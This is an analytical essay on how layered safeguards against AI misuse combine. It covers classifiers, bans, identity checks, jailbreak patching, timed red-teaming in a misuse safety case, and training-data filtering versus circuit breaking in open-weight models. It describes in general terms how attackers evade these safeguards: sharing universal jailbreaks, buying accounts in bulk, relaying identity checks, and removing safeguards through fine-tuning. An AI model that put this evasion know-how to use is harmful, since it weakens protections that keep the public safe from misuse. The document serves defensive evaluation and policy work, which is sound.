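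Many customers objected, especially those in regulated industries. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the compromise. Customers can keep the data in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys, while Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse and stolen credentials. The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

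The system entered public beta in November 2026. According to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026), the system looks for patterns across requests and summarises each suspected threat in a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team can then investigate. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies can't read the conversations.

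This arrangement suits a company whose API key has been stolen or whose employee is misusing the model, because the company wants to stop the misuse and knows its own users. It is much less suited to a customer that is itself the attacker, or a reseller that profits from attackers. A warning sent only to such a customer helps it avoid detection. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards therefore depend on careful eligibility checks. There are no published figures yet on how much misuse the system finds.

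### Identity checks and their cost to legitimate users

Identity checks make accounts harder to replace. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires a physical government ID with a photo, and sometimes a live selfie, from users who want certain capabilities or whose accounts trigger a routine check. Organisations also give their legal name and registration number. When Anthropic suspects resale or access from unsupported countries, it bans accounts that fail the check. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* likewise says that some users must provide government ID, with no exceptions.

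In the retry model, identity checks and bans reinforce each other. Suppose a new account costs the attacker $2, and an identity check raises the price to $200. Without bans, one account is enough, so the check adds $198 to the cost of the attack. With a classifier and immediate bans, the check raises the average cost from $51 to $5,100. Whether that deters an attacker depends on how much the answer is worth to them.

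Identity checks hinder attackers less if they are easy to pass. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group whose software got through automated identity checks on currency exchanges and online marketplaces. The group also lured people to fake verification pages that relayed a real company's check, then took over the session once the victim had proved their identity. Attackers with stolen API keys don't need to pass a check, because the key's owner has already passed any that was required.

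False flags limit how strict a ban can be. The most recent classifier system that Cunningham and colleagues tested refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. If each of those refusals counted as a flag and the flags fell at random, a rule that bans after one flag would have a 39% chance of banning a user who sent 1,000 harmless requests. Requiring three flags lowers that chance to 1.4%. But it also raises an attacker's chance of success on each account from 3.9% to 11%, so the attacker needs an average of about nine accounts instead of about 26.

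However, some users are more likely to be falsely flagged than others. A security researcher whose work triggered the classifier on 1% of requests would almost certainly reach three flags within 1,000 requests. Although the rule protects ordinary users, it would ban the people with the best reasons to ask about dangerous subjects.

Developers can reduce this problem by verifying such users and giving them looser limits. As of October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offers security professionals three levels of access with fewer blocks on legitimate work, such as analysing malware, that classifiers might otherwise interrupt. Applicants describe their work, prove their identity and commit to security rules, and Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days. Only one of the three levels is open to independent researchers, and organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence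 or police customers face more cautious review.

The programme also requires data retention, with some exemptions, so verified users still face monitoring. Until December 15, users at the access level open to individuals can use only API keys that expire after seven days, and after that date they must stop using keys. A short lifetime limits the damage from theft. In one case in the threat report, criminals used a stolen key for about three weeks, and a seven-day expiry would have limited them to one week at most.

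## A safety case that counts the attacker's time

Bans, rate limits and identity checks mostly slow misuse down rather than make it impossible. Classifiers do too, because an attacker needs time to find a wording that gets past them. Time can therefore serve as a common unit for measuring very different safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses it to estimate how much risk remains with all the safeguards in place.

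A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks a broad claim into smaller, testable ones. (Anthropic uses the term "Safety Cases" differently, for its threat summaries.) In 2024, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that it would sketch safety cases for future AI systems, starting with the risk of losing control of them. Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, apply the method to misuse.

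In the safety case, a hypothetical developer wants to show that the expected large-scale harm from its AI assistant, with safeguards, stays below a set threshold. The developer argues that the only serious danger is that the assistant helps novices along one particular route to harm, that the safeguards keep this danger below the threshold, and that the safeguards will stay in place. A novice is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The six safeguards are refusal training, classifiers on requests and answers, identity checks, account bans, a bounty for reported jailbreaks, and patching, which retrains the assistant and the classifiers every day on newly found jailbreaks.

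### Measuring the delay

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the attack. The team that builds the safeguards doesn't see them, so it can't tune the safeguards to the test. Paid red-teamers then try to get the requests answered, in any order and wording. Contractors earn a wage plus a bonus for success, while members of the public are paid only for the answers they get. No red-teamer should own shares in the developer, since a shareholder could gain from a weak attack that helps the launch. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1 by comparing it with what an unprotected model would give.

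The result is a curve for each red-teamer, showing how many requests they got answered after a given number of hours. Skilled red-teamers should be faster than novices, so their hours should understate the delay novices would face.

The developer tests bans separately, because red-teamers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer leaves accounts open, tells red-teamers when it would have banned them, and adds a time penalty for each ban. The penalty is based on how long a second red team takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust it for methods the team can't legally try. If a red-teamer spends 20 hours on jailbreaks and would have been banned 12 times, and each new account takes five hours to obtain, the total is 80 hours.

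The test also has to adjust the timing of patches. In the example, experts judge that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day, so a daily patch limits each jailbreak to about three useful answers. But a red-teamer could use the same jailbreak on the whole list before the first daily patch. The test therefore applies a patch after every three answers or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

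Patching jailbreaks can greatly increase the total time an attacker needs. If a jailbreak takes 20 hours to find and a project needs 60 answers, an attacker whose first jailbreak keeps working spends 20 hours on the search. If the attacker needs a new one after every three answers, the total is 400 hours. But the developer can only patch jailbreaks it knows about, so patching depends on detection as much as bans do. The developer learns of jailbreaks from its output classifiers, the internet and the bounty.

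### From delay to risk

An uplift model converts these hours into the extra damage that the assistant would cause. It needs the following quantities:

- $a$ is the expected number of attempts per year, and $D$ is the expected damage from a successful one;
- $T$ is the total time an attacker persists before stopping, and $f_T(t)$ is its probability density;
- $p(t)$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time $t$ on it. It is $p_{\text{none}}$ without the assistant, $p_{\text{pre}}$ with an unprotected assistant, and $p_{\text{post}}$ with a protected one.

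The risk in each situation is the number of attempts, times the damage, times the chance of success averaged over how long attackers persist:

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt.$$

The uplift is $R_{\text{post}} - R_{\text{none}}$. The paper's formula for $R_{\text{none}}$ contains $p_{\text{pre}}$, which must be a slip for $p_{\text{none}}$. As printed, the uplift would compare the assistant with safeguards to the same assistant without them, so no safeguarded assistant would appear to add risk.

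The safeguards enter through the success curve. Let $r$ be the number of requests the attacker has had answered, $Q$ the number they would make per unit of time with an unprotected assistant, and $E(r)$ the total time they need to evade the safeguards for $r$ requests. Then

$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

The attacker gets the same help and reaches the same chance of success, but later. At two requests a day, 60 requests take 30 days. If evasion adds 45 days, the attacker's chance of success on day 75 is what it would otherwise have been on day 30.

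The formula assumes that attackers keep using the assistant however much time it wastes. With strong enough safeguards, $p_{\text{post}}$ could fall below $p_{\text{none}}$, meaning the attacker would do better with textbooks or another company's model. A sensible attacker would switch, so safeguards on one assistant can reduce its uplift to zero but no further. Once a stack of safeguards has brought uplift close to zero, adding another can reduce it only slightly.

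### When attackers lose patience

Whether the benefits of two delays are super-additive depends on when attackers give up. Suppose attackers make ten attempts a year, each with a 5% chance of doing $100 million of damage if the attacker gets the assistant's full help and no chance otherwise. Without safeguards, every attacker persists long enough to finish, so the expected damage is $50 million a year. Two safeguards each add 20 hours to an attacker's project, or 40 hours together.

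In the first row of the table, 10% of attackers give up if the project takes 20 hours longer, and 80% if it takes 40 hours longer. In the second row, most of those who give up do so within the first 20 extra hours.

| Attackers who give up | Averted by one safeguard | Additive baseline | Independence baseline | Averted by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% within 20 hours, 80% within 40 | $5m | $10m | $9.5m | $40m |
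| 70% within 20 hours, 80% within 40 | $35m | $70m | $45.5m | $40m |

Both stacks avert $40 million. In the first row, the two safeguards together avert four times the sum of their separate effects, while in the second they avert less than either baseline. The safeguards are the same in both rows, so the difference comes entirely from the attackers.

More generally, let $F(x)$ be the share of attackers who give up within $x$ extra hours. If two safeguards cause delays of $d_1$ and $d_2$, and the delays add, the pair is super-additive when

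$$F(d_1+d_2) > F(d_1) + F(d_2).$$

If the same fraction of the remaining attackers gives up every hour, the fractions left after each delay multiply, and two delays together exactly match the independence baseline. Super-additivity therefore requires attackers who become more likely to quit as the project takes longer, perhaps because they run out of money or have a deadline. Two delays can then stop an attacker whom neither would stop alone, just as two measures can together push an infection below its epidemic threshold. But if most would-be attackers are only curious and leave after the first obstacle, the second adds little.

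Clymer and colleagues estimate $T$ by surveying experts. Those estimates will be hard to check because serious attempts at mass harm are rare. Even a developer that measured evasion times carefully might not know whether its safeguards were super-additive.

The super-additive stack is also more fragile. Suppose that quitting is spread evenly within each 20-hour period and that evasion really takes 34 hours instead of 40. Expected damage in the first row rises from $10 million to $20.5 million. In the second row it rises only to $11.5 million. If one safeguard fails completely, expected damage rises to $45 million in the first row and $15 million in the second.

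Average evasion times can mislead for the same reason. If half the attackers need 10 hours and the other half need 70, the average is still 40. But in the first row only 5% of the faster half would give up, so even if everyone in the slower half gave up, the stack would deter about 53% of attackers instead of 80%. The developer needs the spread of times as well as the average, so it helps that the method keeps a curve for each red-teamer.

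Some measures outside the assistant combine more predictably. Clymer and colleagues mention hardening critical infrastructure, which can reduce the damage from a successful attack. In the model, halving $D$ halves whatever risk the other safeguards leave, so such measures always match the independence baseline.

### Do the delays add up?

Adding the times for each safeguard is only one of several possibilities. Imagine two filters that each let through one attempt in 20. If each attempt takes an hour, an attacker needs 20 hours on average to get past either filter alone. If the same trick gets past both, the pair also takes 20 hours. If the attacker can solve the filters one at a time and then combine the two tricks, the pair takes 40 hours. If the attacker can't tell which filter blocked an attempt and has to beat both at once by luck, only one attempt in 400 works, and the pair takes 400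 hours. With the patience in the first row of the table, the pair deters 10% of attackers in the first case and at least 80% in the last.

Clymer and colleagues avoid most of this problem because their red team attacks the refusal training and the classifiers together. They use a separate test only to measure how much each ban delays an attacker. The number of bans comes from the red-team test, so the method preserves the main link, which is between a classifier's flags and the bans they trigger. If the developer changes the classifier, it has to count the bans again.

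The time penalty still misses some effects of a ban. An attacker who buys accounts in bulk spends fewer hours on each than the second red team did, which would make the estimated delay too long. At the $200 per account assumed in the retry model, a novice's $30,000 would buy 150 accounts, enough for about six successful answers even with immediate bans. On the other hand, the hypothetical developer reports the worst cases to the police, and added hours can't properly represent an arrest, which ends the attempt.

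### Attackers who share a method

The model treats attempts as independent, but a jailbreak that takes one person a week to find may take the next person a minute to copy. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the first system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to defeat the second's. This is progress, as AISI says, but the first attack was quick because the expert could use a publicly known method, while the second required a new universal jailbreak. If someone published the new jailbreak, much of the difference could disappear until the developer blocked it.

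Sharing a working method is especially damaging to a stack that relies on exhausting attackers' patience. In the example, two safeguards deter eight attackers out of ten. If one of the remaining two publishes a working method, the eight who were deterred no longer face the delay, and expected damage climbs back towards $50 million.

Clymer and colleagues allow for some of this. Their red-teamers may search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks throughout the deployment, and the developer buys any jailbreak a novice could afford. This should catch jailbreaks sold publicly, but it could miss those shared in a private group. Automation can also cut the hours an attacker needs. In February 2026, AISI announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

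### Three months to respond

Clymer and colleagues also simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes every safeguard useless. In their example, risk takes three months to exceed the threshold because attackers still have weeks or months of work to do.

The developer's rule is to improve the safeguards or restrict access within one month after an evaluation predicts that risk will exceed the threshold. With a three-month lag, the developer has about two months to discover the jailbreak. The month is an arbitrary stand-in for however long a developer needs, and the lag follows from the example's parameters, so neither number is evidence about a real service.

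In the simulation, people who are partway through an attempt when the jailbreak appears keep their progress. The attacker who had spent 75 days making 30 days' progress would then continue at full speed, and 30 days later would have made as much progress as 60 days with an unprotected assistant would allow. The lag therefore depends on whether the safeguards have made attackers give up or only delayed them. A large group of delayed attackers could finish soon after the jailbreak appeared.

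The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change the number or timing of attempts. This seems optimistic, since a widely publicised jailbreak could shorten the lag by attracting new attackers or bringing back some who had given up.

The developer has time to respond only because the harm takes a long time to prepare. Clymer and colleagues say that their argument is difficult to make where a few requests can cause serious harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open question. If one answer is enough to cause the harm, a patch the next day comes too late. More capable models may move more threats into this category by shortening the attacker's preparation, which also shortens the developer's time to respond. AISI reports that AI assistance might cut the design of plasmids, small rings of DNA used in genetic engineering, from weeks to days, although the models it tested still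 struggled to complete a design alone.

When a threat has many possible routes, the test requests may also fail to cover them all. AISI found that safeguards can be uneven even within one category of misuse, with models answering some malicious requests without any jailbreak. An attacker needs no time to evade safeguards for such a request, so a test that omits it will overestimate the delay.

### Combinations in current guidance

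Official guidance on testing safeguards largely leaves developers to decide how to handle combinations. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, asks them to list the safeguards that block harmful behaviour, keep attackers out, or maintain the other safeguards over time. It accepts red-teaming of the whole stack or of individual parts as evidence, and it recommends regular retesting. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which introduced the misuse safety case in May 2025, explains that testing everything at once is often impractical, so the safety case uses separate tests and a combined estimate.

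The Frontier Model Forum gives reasons to test safeguards both individually and in combination. Individual tests find weak components early, while combined tests can reveal weaknesses that arise even when each safeguard works correctly on its own. The Forum adds that some developers have begun writing documents modelled on safety cases and exploring how to use safeguard tests to estimate the remaining risk.

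Anthropic has published how many hours successful red-team attacks took on two of its classifier designs, which is some of the data this kind of safety case needs. But these times leave out everyone who worked longer and failed, and converting them into risk would also require an estimate of how long real attackers keep trying.

*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) measures more directly what a second layer adds. It tests AI assistants for biology whose operators add their own safeguard to the model provider's. In two setups built on Opus models, the provider's safeguards accounted for the assistants' apparent selectivity about which requests they served, and the added layer contributed −4.3 and 0.0 points. Testing only the finished system would have made the second layer look responsible for that selectivity.

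No British rule requires developers to make this comparison. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) acknowledges that AI progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk. AISI wants to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, but it does not seek to impose requirements. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including missing safety evidence before release and the lack of independent verification. It also notes that AISI is not a regulator and relies on voluntary cooperation.

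A developer that wanted to know what each safeguard contributes could repeat the timed red-teaming with one safeguard switched off at a time. For the six in the hypothetical stack, this would take seven runs, including one with all six on, compared with 64 for every possible combination. Each run would need new red-teamers, because the old ones would reuse the jailbreaks they had already found. The results would show how much risk returns when one safeguard fails, and therefore which failures the developer most needs to notice within those two months. They could not establish super-additivity, because they would not show what each safeguard achieves alone.

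## Open-weight models: safeguards that must travel with the model

The developer applies classifiers, account bans, rate limits and daily patches on its own service. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately has no account for the developer to ban and sends the developer no requests to screen. If a classifier comes with the model, the user can delete it. The developer can fix a jailbreak in the next version but can't recall copies people have already downloaded. Of the six safeguards in the hypothetical safety case, only refusal training is built into the model itself.

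Even that is easy to remove with further training (fine-tuning). *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that at most a few hundred steps of fine-tuning had consistently undone earlier attempts to build lasting safeguards into open-weight models. Some models can be misused with little or no fine-tuning. AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, and NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

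### Filtering knowledge out, or suppressing it later

O'Brien and colleagues tried to make a model that never learns the dangerous material. EleutherAI, the research group that led the work, argues in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help with one, even if it never refuses.

Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without a filter on the training data. The filter checked every document against a list of keywords and sent those with at least two listed terms, about 8% of the total, to a small classifier. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed all of those documents. Even the version that used the most computing added less than 1% to the amount needed for training.

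The alternative was circuit breaking, which suppresses knowledge after a model has learned it. It trains the model to scramble its internal activations when it processes harmful text but leave them unchanged for harmless text. A stronger version adds adversarial training, which disturbs the activations to draw out the suppressed knowledge and trains the model to suppress whatever emerges.

The test used multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original set, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that models could guess from the answer choices alone. They also used a second format, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The download page for EleutherAI's unfiltered model, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, lists the scores. The table uses the strict filter. Random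 guessing would score about 25%.

| Measure | Answers shown together | Answers rated separately | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 39.7% |
| Filtering | 35.4% | 24.4% | 29.9% |
| Circuit breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% | 29.3% |
| Filtering and circuit breaking | 25.0% | 26.1% | 25.6% |
| Circuit breaking with adversarial training | 27.4% | 24.4% | 25.9% |
| Filtering and circuit breaking with adversarial training | 27.8% | 24.0% | 25.9% |

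Filtering lowers the average by 9.8 points and circuit breaking by 10.4, which add up to 20.1. Together they lower it by 14.1. The combined effect is sub-additive, as it almost had to be, because a fall of 14.7 points already reduces the model to guessing. The independence baseline, applied to the knowledge above chance, is a score of 26.4%. The measured score of 25.6% is slightly lower, and so better, but the difference is smaller than the likely sampling error. Adding filtering to the stronger version of circuit breaking has no detectable effect on this test.

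### What each measure resists

Dropping the filter on the basis of those scores alone would be a mistake, because circuit breaking quickly stopped working when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the model, even on ordinary Wikipedia text. The later training had presumably only hidden the knowledge. The filtered models had much less to uncover, and they still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of related biology, more than ten times what the best later-training methods had withstood.

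Filtering fails in a different case, when the user supplies a document that contains the answer. A filtered model can then use the document to answer well. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this.

Each measure therefore covers a route that the other leaves open. An attacker who can choose either route could get past either measure alone but would have trouble with the pair, so combining them can give more protection than the sum of their separate effects. However, an attack that combined methods defeated every defence in the study, including the pair, so this extra benefit holds only against attackers who don't combine methods.

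How many would stop short depends on cost. The fine-tuning took less than a day on two specialised chips, so computing power is not much of an obstacle, but good training text may be. O'Brien and colleagues note that the data and questions they used cost over $200,000 to produce, more than six times the budget of the novice in the safety case, and that truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. The document route is also limited, because a person who already has the right document could simply read it, though a model could still help a novice understand it.

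On a developer's own service, the same gap in filtering can be useful, because the developer could keep dangerous knowledge out of the model and supply it as documents only to verified users, such as vaccine researchers. Filtering would then make identity checks more valuable, because an impostor who fooled the model but not the identity check would get little dangerous knowledge from it.

Extra layers did not always help. O'Brien and colleagues also tried training filtered models on documents with deliberately false biology. They found no compelling benefit over filtering alone, and the models' scores on the dangerous questions often went up. Combining strict filtering with plain circuit breaking lowered scores on tests of general ability by 3.5 points, compared with 0.5 and 1.9 points for each alone. The version with adversarial training showed no such loss.

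The models were small and had not been trained to follow instructions, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from doing laboratory work. Filtering also seems better at keeping models from learning facts than at preventing bad behaviour. Other researchers filtered out toxic text and found that their models were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs precise information to explain a laboratory technique but not to be abusive.

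### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking ability is harder to filter out than biology knowledge, because much of it is ordinary programming skill. Moonshot tried to filter it out of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, in October 2026. Maier (2026) reports that Moonshot saw the model's ability to exploit software flaws rise steadily during training. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the later reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

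Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Each had three attempts to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released one 81%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. K3 had solved 33.3%.

The cuts worked in that they doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. But without them, the new training would have raised the score by 57 points, and they removed only a sixth of that gain. The protected model is still far more capable of attack than its predecessor, so a partial safeguard can't guarantee that the next model will be safer than the last.

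How much the 9.5 points matter depends on how many flaws the attack requires. Assuming success on each flaw is independent, the cuts lower the attacker's chance of success only from 99% to 96% if either of two flaws is enough, but from 61% to 35% if the attack requires five flaws in a row.

The result is not a fair test of filtering training data from the start. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training on top, so it kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking. A model trained from scratch on filtered data might be worse at hacking than K3.1 Pro, but it might also be worse at writing and repairing software.

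Maier reports that Moonshot defends the release by arguing that open weights should not extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But closed models come with classifiers and bans, so an attacker may get more usable help from a somewhat weaker model that nobody monitors than from a stronger one that refuses and reports them.

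### When misuse moves to another model

Constantin reports that DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same hacking test. An attacker who can download either model will take the better one. So although Moonshot's cuts lowered its own model's score by 9.5 points, they lowered the best score available from the two models by only 4.8 points, from 90.5% to 85.7%.

The same problem affects a closed service whose users can go elsewhere, much as infections from outside a trial community limited what a local HIV package could achieve. Suppose 100 attackers start at one service, and each has a 50% chance of causing harm with the model's full help. Without safeguards, the expected number of harmful incidents is 50. The service then adds safeguards that block 90 of the attackers. Based on its own tests, the service would expect to avert 45 incidents, but some of the 90 may switch to a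 second, unprotected model, while the rest give up.

| Blocked attackers who switch | Chance of harm with the second model | Incidents expected | Incidents averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5 | 45 |
| All | 50% | 50 | 0 |
| All | 30% | 32 | 18 |
| Half | 30% | 18.5 | 31.5 |

In general, if $N$ attackers start at the service and its safeguards block a share $b$ of them, the number of incidents averted is

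$$N b\,(h_A - m\,h_B),$$

where $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the chances of harm with the first and second models, and $m$ is the share of blocked attackers who switch. The service's own tests can measure $b$, but $m$ and $h_B$ depend on other companies and on the attackers.

If the second model is also a closed service, its provider can add safeguards too. Suppose these are as strong as the first provider's, the two models are equally capable, and every blocked attacker switches to the other service. Safeguards on only one service then avert nothing. If both services have them and the failures are independent, 10 attackers get help from the first and 9 more from the second, so the expected number of incidents falls from 50 to 9.5. The combined effect is strongly super-additive. Competing services do better if their safeguards miss the same attacks, whereas successive layers of safeguards should miss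 different ones. If the 10 attackers who defeat the first service's safeguards are the only ones who could defeat the second's, the expected number of incidents falls to 5.

The provider of an open-weight model can't ban anyone, but it can make the model less useful for harm. In the example, filtering that lowers $h_B$ from 50% to 30% averts no incidents while the closed service is unprotected, because attackers use that service instead. Safeguards on the closed service also avert none while the open model is just as capable. Using both averts 18 incidents. Making Moonshot's model less useful for harm therefore helps more when other developers guard their services well, and their safeguards help more when Moonshot does this.

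Real values of $m$ are hard to find. The operator of the covert biology platform that Anthropic shut down rerouted questions to more permissive models, but one case involving a determined operator doesn't show how common switching is. Many people who are only curious probably give up at the first refusal.

### How far open models lag behind

The chance of harm with the second model depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December. The research group Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, measured by the length of task that a model can complete.

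The gap may be wider for the abilities that matter for misuse. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* made that estimate in October for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that then ranked highest among open-weight models on Epoch's index of hacking ability. K3.1 Pro came out a week later, so the gap could have narrowed since. Public benchmarks may also understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones.

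A closed service's safeguards still have some value if open models lag behind it by only a few months. Suppose the 100 attackers in the example arrive evenly over a year, the open model is useless to them until it catches up, and everyone the service blocks then switches to it. The safeguards prevent 15 incidents if the lag is four months, and about 24 if it is six and a half. Whether the benefit lasts after the open model catches up depends on the threat. If a fixed level of ability is enough to cause the harm, as it may be for some biological weapons, the safeguards only delay it. In hacking, defenders also improve, so an attacker with an older model may face software that its owners have already repaired with a newer one.

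Open models' lower capability limits them most in long attacks. In the tests NIST describes, Kimi K3 reached an average of step 17 in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. But open models can already do some harmful tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October report in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 per attack, before users had received the updates.

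Switching also takes effort, though perhaps less than the size of the models suggests. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at one byte each it needs 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Most attackers would have to rent it from a hosting company. Price is unlikely to put them off, since Mozilla found that the best open model cost 60% as much as the leading closed one. But a hosting company can run classifiers and ban accounts, just as a developer can. If it did, anyone who can't run the model at home would again face some of the safeguards. This protection would weaken as smaller models improve. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year or less.
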